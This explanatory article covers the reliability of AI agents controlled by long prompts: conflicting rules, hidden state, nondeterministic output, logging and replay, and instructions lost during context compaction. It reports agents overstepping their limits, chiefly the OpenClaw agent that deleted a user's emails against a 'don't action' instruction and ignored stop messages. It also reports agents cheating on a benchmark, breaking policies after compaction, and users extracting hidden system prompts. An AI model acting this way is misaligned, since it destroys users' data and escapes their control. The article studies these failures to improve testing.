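# Reliability of agents controlled by large prompts: brittleness, hidden state and testing

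## What it means to control an agent with a prompt

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses a series of actions, such as looking up a record or sending a payment, to complete a task. Developers commonly control agents with a prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language, sometimes many pages long, about what the agent should do, in what order and under which conditions. In older software, a programmer would have written much of this as code. Writing it in prose makes an agent quick to build and able to handle unusual requests, but also hard to test, because nobody can tell from the prompt alone how the model will act on it.

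### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes text and continues it. Developers first train it on a vast body of text to predict the next word, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, according to the *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The model works in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 characters of English. At each position the model computes how likely every possible next token is, software picks one, and the process repeats. The pick is usually partly random, and a setting called "temperature" controls how random it is.

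The context is all the text the model receives at one step, and its maximum size is called the context window. The system prompt, near the top of the context, contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's messages. A customer using a shop's chatbot normally doesn't see it.

The model can only output text, so the developer also gives it tools for actions such as issuing refunds. A tool is a function in ordinary software, and the context includes its name, a description and the inputs it needs. To call a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and values for those inputs, for instance "issue a refund, order 4417, $60". Other software then runs the function and adds the result to the context.

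The agent loop repeats this process. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles the prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a message with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of calls. The model retains nothing between calls. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that each new call resends the full history, including the system prompt. The model therefore interprets the instructions anew at each step, along with a growing record of what has happened.

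The ordinary software that does all this is the harness. It assembles the model's input, runs the tools and manages the history. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the relation as a sum, agent = model + harness, and Anthropic draws the same line in its documentation for Claude Code, its own coding agent: Claude Code is the harness, Claude the model inside it. (Usage is a bit loose. Bolin often writes "agent" for the harness alone.)

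### A refund agent

As an example, an imaginary online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The system prompt contains 40 rules in plain English. The harness gives the model four tools: look up an order, issue a refund, cancel an order, and transfer the conversation to a person.

Of the 40 rules, the two that matter most for what follows are "refund entitled customers at once" and "refunds above $200 need a manager's approval". Both are sensible, and for most orders they don't conflict. But when a customer entitled to a $260 refund asks for it, they do, and nothing in the prompt determines which rule takes priority.

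### How control logic gets into prose

Control logic is the part of a system that decides what happens, when, and under which conditions. Programmers write it as branches, loops and checks, while in a prompt it looks like a staff handbook. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, includes a retail policy that shows most of the forms this logic takes. The policy sets an order of steps by requiring the agent to authenticate the user first, even one who has already supplied a user ID. It makes any change to the database conditional on the agent listing the details and getting an explicit yes. It limits the agent to one customer per conversation. As an exception, the agent transfers the user to a human "if and only if" the request falls outside what the agent can do. A programmer could write each of these rules in a line or two of code.

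Even so, the model may not apply them as code would. The same retail policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. In a run that *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces, a customer wanted the refund for a tablet sent to a credit card. The agent looked up the order, which the customer had paid for with a gift card, and then offered to send $989.70 to the Mastercard. It had the fact it needed but failed to compare it correctly with the rule, which would be trivial for a conventional program.

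Developers end up writing programs in English by reasonable steps, without really setting out to. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises them to start from existing operating procedures, support scripts and policy documents, turn these into numbered instructions, and add conditional steps for edge cases such as a missing order number. It also supplies a prompt that tells a model to do the conversion. After that, each complaint or mishap gives developers a reason to add another sentence.

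In February 2026, the system prompt was 1,490 lines long in Claude Code, 298 in Codex CLI and 245 in Google's Gemini CLI, according to *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026), an analysis of faults in the three prompts. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* that Anthropic has since cut Claude Code's prompt by that amount.

Often the harness assembles an agent's instructions from several text files at run time, so there is no single prompt. *Instruction Bleed* (Lin and Liu, 2026) calls an agent prompt-composed when people write its decision logic (scoring rubrics, the sequence of work, the criteria for choosing a tool) as text for a model to interpret, while code handles only routine input and output. Each separate section or file is a prompt module. The paper's largest example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose users combine a personality file, a file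 of orchestration rules and a selection from more than 10,000 skill modules written by other users. No single author has checked the combination that a given user runs.

### Prose and code compared

If the shop's programmer had to write the two refund rules as code, the result might be this:

```
if customer_is_entitled:
    if amount > 200 and not manager_approved:
        hand_over(order)
    else:
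        issue_refund(order, amount)
```

Writing it forces the shop to decide that approval comes before speed. The English version let the shop put off that decision, and the model now makes it for each customer.

Code also has a grammar that a machine can check, so a program with a missing bracket will not start. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Promptware Engineering* that natural language has no universal standard of correctness, and that a slip in a prompt may be harmless or may subtly alter the meaning. Writing "orders above $200" instead of "refunds above $200" changes the rule, but no grammar check will flag the mistake because both phrases are good English.

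Prompts also lack the scoping that programs have. A variable inside one function of a program does not normally affect another function, but attention, the mechanism inside the model that relates tokens to each other, works across the entire context. A heading such as "Cancellations" is therefore, as Lin and Liu put it, a writing convention. The model has probably learned from its training to respect headings to some degree, but nothing enforces this. In Claude Code, when two settings files give different values for one option, the harness follows a fixed order of precedence and uses the value from the higher layer. Anthropic states that the harness joins instruction files together and that none overrides another, so any disagreement between them is left to the model to resolve. Some providers label the parts of a context by rank, with the system's text above the developer's and the developer's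 above the user's. This helps when a customer contradicts the shop, but not when two rules in the same system prompt conflict.

Repeatable execution is the difference that people notice soonest. The five lines above take the same branch for the same inputs every time. For agents, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, use a compact notation, which they devised for agents that do statistics but which fits others equally well:

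$$Q = \mathcal{A}_r(D, \Xi)$$

Here $Q$ is what the agent produces, $r$ is the prompt, $D$ is the data, $\Xi$ is the randomness in the model's responses and sometimes in its tools, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the model, tools and settings, all held fixed. Two runs with the same $r$ and $D$ can produce different $Q$ because $\Xi$ is drawn anew for each run.

Finally, many faults in code stop the program with an error message, whereas a model given a faulty prompt still answers. A compiler does not detect conflicts between business rules, but the order of the lines resolves each conflict the same way every time, and anyone can read that order in the code. Mason found "ALWAYS use" and "NEVER use" instructions for the same tool in Claude Code's prompt, and a contradiction like that raises no error and leaves no warning in a log.

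*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail to mention such conflicts. Each of five models received two opposing personas of equal standing, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse. When asked directly whether the two were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. When they were given an ordinary task, half of their responses never mentioned it, and only 7% stated that the two could not both be met. In 45%, the model followed one persona and dropped the other. These were small and mid-sized models, and a persona is vaguer than a refund rule, so the percentages should not be applied to a current frontier agent. But the pattern is probably more general. *ConInstruct* (2025) tested conflicting constraints within instructions and also found that models were good at detecting conflicts when that was the task but mostly did not tell the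 user about them. Claude models were a partial exception, showing more awareness of the conflicts as the number of conflicts grew.

The shop therefore sends the $260 customer a polite message and either refunds them or makes them wait, and nobody learns that two rules conflicted.

### The case for prompts

Rules written in a prompt are quick to change. Editing a sentence takes a minute, and a head of customer service who has never programmed can do it, as well as read the prompt's other rules and object to them. A better reason to control an agent this way is that it can handle cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a customer writes that the parcel went to her late father's address and that the card he paid with no longer exists. A conventional refund program has no branch for this, but an agent can work out what she needs, or at least recognize that a person should take over. OpenAI's guide recommends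 agents for work that requires judgement, such as refund approval, or whose rules have become too unwieldy to maintain. Where neither applies, it says a deterministic solution may be enough.

There is also experimental evidence that prose instructions can control an agent. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, on three customer-service procedures: travel booking and Zoom support, with 14 steps each, and insurance claims, with 55. One agent had the whole flowchart as text in its system prompt. The other ran under LangGraph, a framework that kept track of the current step outside the model and supplied only the instructions for that step. In 200 simulated conversations per procedure, the agent with the whole flowchart in its prompt failed in 11.5% for travel booking,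 0.5% for Zoom support and 5% for insurance claims. The LangGraph agent failed in 24%, 9% and 17%. A second judge model, from a different company, also rated the agent with the full prompt higher on task success, accuracy and consistency.

This is a strong result, but LangGraph, the losing side, called the model an extra time at each fork to choose the branch. The experiment therefore compares a model given the whole procedure with a model given it in pieces. No condition used code to test whether an amount exceeds 200. The judges scored the quality of the conversation, not how often an agent did something forbidden.

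Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, went further and moved part of the harness itself into prose, which set out the stages of the work and when to verify, retry and stop. On a benchmark of software bugs, the original code harness solved 67% of tasks and the prose version 73%. On desktop tasks the two were about even, at 47.1% and 46.3%. For the bug-fixing harness, a policy document of 2,900 tokens replaced 60,100 tokens of code materials, which makes it easier to review. However, the prose version used nearly eight times as many input tokens on the bug tasks, and Pan and colleagues kept tests, parsers and other exact operations in code throughout.

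Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position in *LLM-as-Code*. They argue that looping, branching and sequencing are deterministic work, and that handing them to a probabilistic system causes unreliability that neither a better prompt nor a stronger model can rule out. They would therefore have the program hold all the control flow and call the model only where a task needs reasoning or writing. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because prose can give better results on average without guaranteeing the result in any particular case. Good average results are enough for the tone of an apology, but the shop would like a guarantee about how the agent handles a payment above $200.

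### Brittleness, hidden state and the testing problem

Brittleness means large or unexpected changes in behaviour after small changes that should not matter. For example, Lin and Liu tested an agent that rates job openings. When they added one irrelevant category to a shared rules file, the agent's scores for how well a candidate's CV fitted the job rose by an average of 0.17 points on a five-point scale.

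Hidden state is anything that affects the agent's behaviour but is not in the prompt its developer reads. In September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted Claude as saying that further blocks of unpublished instructions follow its published system prompt, depending on which features are switched on.

Testing an agent is harder than testing code because a successful test shows only what the agent did in one run, with one wording and one history, and the next run may differ. If the refund agent pays out without approval in one run out of twenty, a tester who tries the $260 claim once has a 95% chance of missing the fault.

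## Recording everything that shapes the agent's behaviour

To find out why the refund agent paid a customer without approval, the shop's developer needs to know exactly what the model received in that run. This input consists of the system prompt and hidden state, which can change while the prompt stays identical.

### An inventory of hidden state

The table gives an example of how each item could change without the refund agent's developer noticing. A feature flag is a switch that turns part of a product on for some users and off for others.

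| What shapes the run | How it can change unseen |
|---|---|
| Prompt sections behind feature flags | A colleague switches on a "holiday returns" section for a tenth of customers |
| Tool descriptions | The payment company rewords the description of its refund tool |
| Project instruction files | The warehouse team edits a returns file that the harness adds to the prompt |
| Memory | The harness inserts a note that the agent saved months ago |
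| Retrieved documents | The search index updates, and a different policy page comes first |
| Reminders from the harness | After 30 messages, the harness adds a line asking for brevity |
| Earlier turns | The harness trims old messages, or summarizes them and loses a rule |
| Stored reasoning | The harness or the provider drops it between two steps |
| Reasoning-effort setting | A new model has a different default |
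| Model version | The provider points the same name at a newer model |
| The provider's servers | Load, hardware and serving software vary from hour to hour |

Some of this text exists only at run time. In April 2026 Codex CLI gained a command that keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal or uses up its token budget. As far as Willison could tell, the feature consists mainly of two prompt files that the harness adds at the end of a turn. The harness changes too. The five coding agents that Ben Sghaier and colleagues followed averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and in one run they reproduce, the harness updated itself without the user doing anything.

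Stored reasoning is harder to inspect. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and the harness sends it back at the next step for the model to build on. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, developers receive this reasoning in blocks that omit the readable text by default, and they must return the blocks unmodified or get an error. Reasoning can also disappear without an error. On Claude Fable 5.2 and three other recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic states that its API (the interface developers' software uses to call the model) drops blocks from any other account and continues with the request. Switching models can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that this model can read the reasoning of earlier Claude models, but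 not the reverse. A harness can also lose reasoning, as Claude Code once did because of a bug.

The reasoning-effort setting controls how much of this reasoning the model does. A developer who leaves it unset gets the default, which varies by model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for its API, gives the default as no reasoning for GPT-5.1 and medium for most earlier models. The same effort level can also mean different things in different models. Anthropic changed the number of tokens each level corresponds to between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and advises developers to test the levels again.

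Sometimes a setting never reaches the model. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, announced that it had ignored one effort setting for recent Claude models until June 22, 2026, when it began passing the setting on. A developer who had chosen "low" in May was getting the default, and would have seen the agent's behaviour change in June without editing anything.

A model's name does not always refer to one fixed model. OpenAI's gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 refers to one snapshot, but the company can move the name gpt-5.2 to a newer one. Anthropic's claude-opus-5 is fixed, although its name has no date. But Anthropic offers an option that sends a request to another model when a safety filter refuses it, so two steps of one run may come from different models.

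### Why the same input can give different output

Suppose the developer matches every item they can see. The output may still differ, partly by design. A model gives each possible next token a score, $z_i$, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example for a support agent with four possible next actions, treating each as a single token:

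| Next action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, this agent would look up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and deny the request in about 2. A different token may change only a phrase in a chat, but in an agent it can lead to a different tool call, whose result then affects every later step.

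At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software takes the token with the highest score instead. With no random draw, identical input should give identical output, but on most servers it doesn't.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the sum. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A model's scores come from a huge number of such sums. Adding in a different order changes the scores slightly, and when two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one has the highest score.

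*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, rejects the usual explanation for why the order would vary, which is that the parallel cores of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. One matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on such a chip, gave exactly the same result every time.

A server processes requests from many users together in batches of varying size, and the size determines how its code adds up the numbers. When there are many requests, each core can do the whole sum for one request. When there are few, some cores would sit idle, so the code splits a single request's sum among several cores and combines the partial sums at the end, which changes the order of addition. The $260 refund request may therefore get slightly different scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet, even though no text passes between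 customers' requests.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to Qwen3-235B, a model that anyone can download and run. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 distinct versions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then switched the server to batch-invariant code, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

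The remedy slows generation. In a separate test with a much smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one.

A bare tool call probably contains few near-ties. But agents often write a lot of reasoning before they call a tool, and a thousand tokens of free prose contain many near-ties, so the shop should still expect the problem.

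Caching, like batching, can make the same request produce different answers. Servers often keep their intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuse them, which saves a lot of computation when an agent sends the same long system prompt at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this caching caused divergence even when requests were sent strictly one at a time, because reuse changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass. The paper also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

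Developers who run a model on their own machines can now get repeatable output without writing special code, because SGLang and vLLM, two programs for serving models, both have a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 distinct outputs in 50 trials of various prompts in normal mode, and exactly one per test in deterministic mode. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of SGLang's deterministic mode at about 34%. One setting turns the mode on in vLLM, though vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes it as beta and warns of slower performance.

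*LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing determinism on a shared server cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why people mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) tries to avoid the slowdown by padding batches to a constant shape, since most standard code already gives a token the same result at any position in a batch of a given shape.

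Users of the large commercial models have fewer options. OpenAI has deprecated its seed parameter, which was meant to make the random draws repeatable, and warns on its reference page that "Determinism is not guaranteed". The page refers developers to system_fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI alters its serving setup. In *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* (2023), OpenAI expected such changes a few times a year. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* notes that it is not uncommon for responses to vary even when the seed and fingerprint both match.

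Many current agents can't be run at temperature zero. Claude Opus 5 returns an error if the temperature is set to anything but its default, and Anthropic tells developers to omit the setting on the newer Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept parameters like temperature either, according to a developers' table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

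The shop would gain more from a good record of each run than from determinism. Determinism guarantees the same answer to the same text, but customers rarely send the same text twice. A deterministic agent can also make the same mistake 1,000 times in a row.

### Saving and replaying a run

The best place to record is the point where the harness sends its request to the provider, because the harness has finished assembling the text by then. This works even for closed software. Willison read Claude Code's system prompt by intercepting it, without access to the program's source code. For the refund agent, the procedure would be:

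1. Save the exact context of every step, including tool descriptions and reasoning blocks, along with the model's full reply. Hydari and Iqbal would also log retries, failed checks and changes to the agent's state, because the final answer alone often hides where two runs parted.
2. Compute a fingerprint for each part of the context. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software derives from a text, and changing one comma produces a different code. Separate fingerprints for the system prompt, the tools, each file and the memory let a developer find the part that changed in seconds.
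3. Fix the versions of the model and the harness, set the reasoning effort explicitly, and save whatever settings the provider reports back. For GPT-5.6, for instance, OpenAI tells developers to check a response field that concerns the reuse of earlier reasoning.
4. Store each tool result and its time. By next week the order database will have moved on, and looking up the same order may give a different answer.
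5. Replay the run from the saved material.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenTelemetry, a framework for recording what software does. Each exchange with the user gets its own record, with an entry for every significant operation, such as a model call, a tool call or a memory lookup. A conversation number links the exchanges. A shop's records will contain names, addresses and complaints, so the shop should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

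A replay that uses recorded model replies tests only the harness. Kohl and colleagues replace the model with a stand-in that returns preset replies, which makes a test repeatable. The shop could feed in a recorded call for a $260 refund and check that the harness reads the amount correctly and passes it to the right tool. This test wouldn't show whether the model would make the same call tomorrow, because it doesn't run the model. To test the model, the developer must send it the saved context more than once and collect fresh replies, since agents vary in how consistent they are from run to run.

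If the model generates fresh replies during a replay, it may call a different tool, and the record will contain no result for that call. The developer can stop the replay there or connect a simulated shop, but should never connect the live refund tool. Claude runs should also be replayed from the original account or a linked one. Otherwise the API may drop the stored reasoning without returning an error, and the replay will differ from the original run.

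### Two runs with the same prompt

Suppose two customers ask for a $260 refund on the same afternoon, and both are entitled to it. The agent transfers the first to a person for approval and pays the second at once. The system prompt was identical. Since two of its rules conflict, chance could explain the difference, and a developer who had saved only the prompt and the final messages couldn't get any further. The fingerprints, shortened here to four characters, narrow it down:

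| Part of the context | First customer | Second customer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 9f3a | 9f3a |
| Tool descriptions | 41c7 | 41c7 |
| Returns-policy file | b86e | b86e |
| Memory | empty | e02b |
| Customer's messages | 7d10 | c5f4 |

The customers worded their messages differently. The memory also differs, because the harness inserted a note that the agent had saved in March: "Manager has approved refund for this customer." That approval was for a $240 order, but the note has no date or order number, so the model could take it as approval for the new refund.

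To test whether the note is the cause, the developer takes the second customer's context from just before the payment and requests 20 replies with the note in place and 20 with it deleted. If the agent seeks approval in 3 replies with the note and 18 without it, the note is very probably the cause, which rereading the 40 rules would not have revealed. The developer should start from the first step that contained the note, since any reasoning stored after that may already rely on it. The part of the system that saves notes should then be changed to add an order number and an expiry date.

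### Whether vendors should publish their prompts

Even a careful record omits any text that the provider adds after receiving the request. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, without supplying it, and got the right answer. When Willison added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so the date came from hidden text that the developer's system prompt did not replace. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what appears to be that text, which also sets the default level of detail to 3 out of 10. Willison couldn't confirm the wording but thought it accurate. If OpenAI raised that 3 to a 5, the shop's refund messages would probably get longer, and the shop couldn't find the cause in its records.

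Willison (2025) argues that a vendor who conceals an agent's system prompt and tool descriptions is "deliberately hiding the most useful documentation" from its most sophisticated users. Published prompts support this. Anthropic's archive of system prompts for its Claude chat apps goes back to July 2024, and Willison turned it into a version history to see what changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Codex's instructions for GPT-5.5 forbid any mention of goblins, trolls, pigeons and other creatures unless it is clearly relevant, and users whose work involves such creatures would want to know about that rule.

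Vendors seldom defend secrecy in public, so one has to infer much of their case. A prompt may have taken months of testing, and a competitor could copy it in a minute. Its list of prohibitions may help people looking for ways around them. Secrecy also lets a vendor revise the text without justifying each sentence. Anthropic comes closest to stating a reason, though only for stored reasoning. It restricts access because the reasoning can contain private information, and to hinder distillers, who train rival models on Claude's output.

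The security argument for keeping prompts secret is weak, because prompts leak. In July 2025 Willison asked for the full instructions behind ChatGPT's study mode in several ways and got the same text each time. Attackers can do this too, while an ordinary developer has only a text that nobody has confirmed. Published prompts can also be incomplete. xAI publishes the prompts for its Grok chatbot, but it updated the published files by hand. After Grok produced antisemitic posts that same month, the company blamed prompt text that was missing from those files.

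Fear of copying is a better reason for secrecy when the vendor sells a finished product, such as a chat app. It is less persuasive for text that a vendor inserts into the requests of paying developers, who are responsible for what their agents do. A vendor could keep the wording private and still include its version number in every response, much as OpenAI's system_fingerprint does for its servers. The shop would then at least know what day the hidden text changed.

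## How rules are lost when the context is shortened

During a long run, the harness may remove instructions that the agent was following. An agent that keeps calling tools eventually fills its context window, and the harness then replaces the history with a shorter version, usually a summary. Developers call this compaction. The summary usually describes the task well enough for the agent to continue, but it often omits the user's rules about how to do it.

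### What happens during compaction

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe a procedure that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and several other agents share:

1. Before each call to the model, the harness checks how long the context has become. If it is close to the limit, compaction starts.
2. The harness sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the task, and asks for a summary. Anthropic's standard request is for anything that would help the work continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc."
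3. The harness drops the old messages from the context. A full record often stays in storage, but the model no longer receives it.
4. The agent starts afresh with the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the summary and an instruction to continue.

Compaction usually starts when the context fills 90–95% of the window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Some developers compact much sooner, because models become less accurate as the context grows. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

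Compaction shortens the history drastically. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models summarize histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the average summary was between 350 and 860 tokens, depending on the model and the material. Histories of 10,000 tokens produced summaries of similar length, so the summary of a longer history has less room for each detail.

The next compaction works from this summary and whatever has happened since, so a rule missing from the first summary will also be missing from the second unless somebody restates it. The harness could summarize the full record each time instead, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning 800,000 tokens into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes.

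### Which instructions survive

Compaction normally leaves the system prompt and the tool descriptions intact, since the harness resends them with every call. Other instructions survive only if the summary repeats them. For the refund agent, the division might look like this:

| Instruction | Where it is | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| "Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval" | System prompt | Unchanged |
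| "Refunds go to the original payment method" | Tool description | Unchanged |
| "Tell me which orders you'd cancel, but don't cancel any yet" | Customer's message | Depends on the summary |
| "No more refunds on this account today" | Manager's message in mid-conversation | Depends on the summary |
| "We don't take back opened software" | Policy page the agent looked up | Depends on the summary |

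An instruction file stays in the context if the harness inserts it into every request. If the agent instead opened it once with a tool, its text is part of the history and can be lost when the history is shortened.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave three models the same company policies in different parts of the context and then compacted the context. Compaction caused no extra violations when the policy was in the system prompt. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the policy was in a user's standing instruction, 45 points when it was in a memory entry, and 33 points when it was in a tool result.

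### A deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, gave the OpenClaw agent access to a real email inbox. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted by Willison). The agent started deleting emails anyway and kept going after Yue sent several messages telling it to stop. Yue had to run to the computer to shut it down. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same arrangement had worked in a test inbox for weeks. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction in the process.

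This explanation is plausible, but it rests on Yue's own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records it as such. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which Yue describes deleting every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files beforehand, and wonders whether she missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new messages telling it to stop. The extent of the damage is unclear, since Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

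Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could produce this kind of failure. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and used the same summary request as OpenClaw. The user asked the agent to go through 460 emails and suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the context once, when it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then told the agent to carry on, without approving any deletion. The researchers made 20 summaries this way and continued each with five different phrases, such as "Keep going", giving 100 sessions.

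None of the 100 sessions had a deletion before compaction, and 30 had at least one afterwards. The rule was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, of which 28 had deletions (37%). It was present in the other 25, of which 2 had deletions (8%). The sessions came from only 20 summaries, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would be. No comparison group went past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so the rise from 0 to 30 may partly reflect agents becoming more inclined to delete things as they near the end of an inbox. The difference between 37% and 8% is better evidence that losing the rule matters, because both groups had reached the same stage.

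### How often summaries lose rules

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted one of 15 rules, such as "Never include my name in your replies", at the start of histories from chats, tool-using agents and research agents. After compaction, a judge model checked whether the rule was still there. On average 17% of the rules survived. (The judge agreed with a human on all 50 summaries that both examined.)

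That average covers very different results. Two methods that shorten the text without writing a summary kept almost none of the rules. GPT-5.4-mini, using OpenClaw's summary request, kept 98% of the rules in research histories but 7% in chats. Without GPT-5.4-mini, the average falls to about 6%, so the exact figure reflects the choice of methods more than the behavior of any particular agent.

Inserted rules may also be unusually easy to lose. They were unrelated to the surrounding text, and each chat history joined more than a hundred separate conversations, so a summarizer could reasonably treat an early remark as no longer relevant. To check this, Wang and colleagues collected 126 rules from people's real requests to fix or change software, along with the histories of the agents that did the work. No method kept more than 28.6% of these rules.

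Rules near the end of a history were kept more often. In tool-using histories, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's request kept 36% of rules from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. Rules were also kept more often when they were introduced with "This is an important constraint" or when the history was shorter.

Salle and colleagues studied larger models. In ProgramBench, one of their benchmarks, an agent must rebuild a program from scratch, given a copy that it can run but not read. The first message forbids copying the original, using the internet and submitting work that isn't original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules and the tenth about two, although the models were explicitly told to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.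 Part of the increase over time may come from the mix of models, because the GPT models compacted their context far more often at low thresholds and so account for more of the later summaries. People who checked 110 summaries found that the model judging them erred mostly by marking lost rules as kept, so the real losses may be slightly higher.

Overall, fewer constraints seemed to be lost in real conversations. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of people's work with coding agents, and extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6% of the constraints on what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of the limits on what the agent could touch. When a second judge model from another company was used, the measured overall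 loss was 24.5% instead of 19%.

Differences in the constraints and models partly explain the gap between the 81% and Wang's 17%. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints described features, which are usually obvious from the work itself. The sessions also used other models, and the users' constraints were about the task at hand. The losses of 36% and 37% are more relevant to deciding whether to trust an agent with "don't cancel anything yet", since that instruction is about conduct.

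### Whether the agent then breaks them

A lost rule does no harm if the agent would have behaved properly anyway. In Chen's main experiment, each run began with a policy, continued with routine work, and ended with a request for something the policy forbade, such as emailing a contract to someone outside the company. Ordinary code, rather than a judge model, counted violations by checking the tool call for the forbidden action. The experiment used nine tasks and seven models, with 1,323 runs across all conditions.

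No agent broke the policy while it was in the context. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received a policy. Chen also had a judge model sort summaries from five of the models by whether the policy survived, including some from runs with text planted to get the policy removed. Agents broke the policy in none of the 90 runs where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't.

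Violations rose most for company-specific rules. The increase was 50 points for policies such as a $100 spending limit, but only 6 for rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. The shop's $200 approval rule is also company-specific, because a model would not have learned this shop's threshold in training.

Whether an agent follows its rules can depend more on the model that writes the summary than on the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the policy in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. Developers who use a cheaper model for summarizing should therefore test that model too.

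Chen's 30% is partly due to a deliberately tight word limit. In a separate test, the violation rate was 7% with 300-word summaries and 28% with 15-word summaries. The rate also varied by model, from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, though each model had only 27 runs per condition.

Not every violation comes from compaction. In the ProgramBench runs where agents cheated, they started before the first summary, so compaction can't explain the cheating. A rule can also become less effective while it is still in the context. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b uncompacted histories with a rule at the start, then asked it to choose between two actions, one of which broke the rule. It chose correctly 59% to 71% of the time, depending on the type of history, compared with about 50% expected without the rule. When the rule came after a summary, right before the question,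 it chose correctly more than 93% of the time with every compaction method. Rules were probably easier for Chen's agents to follow because their histories were only a few thousand tokens long.

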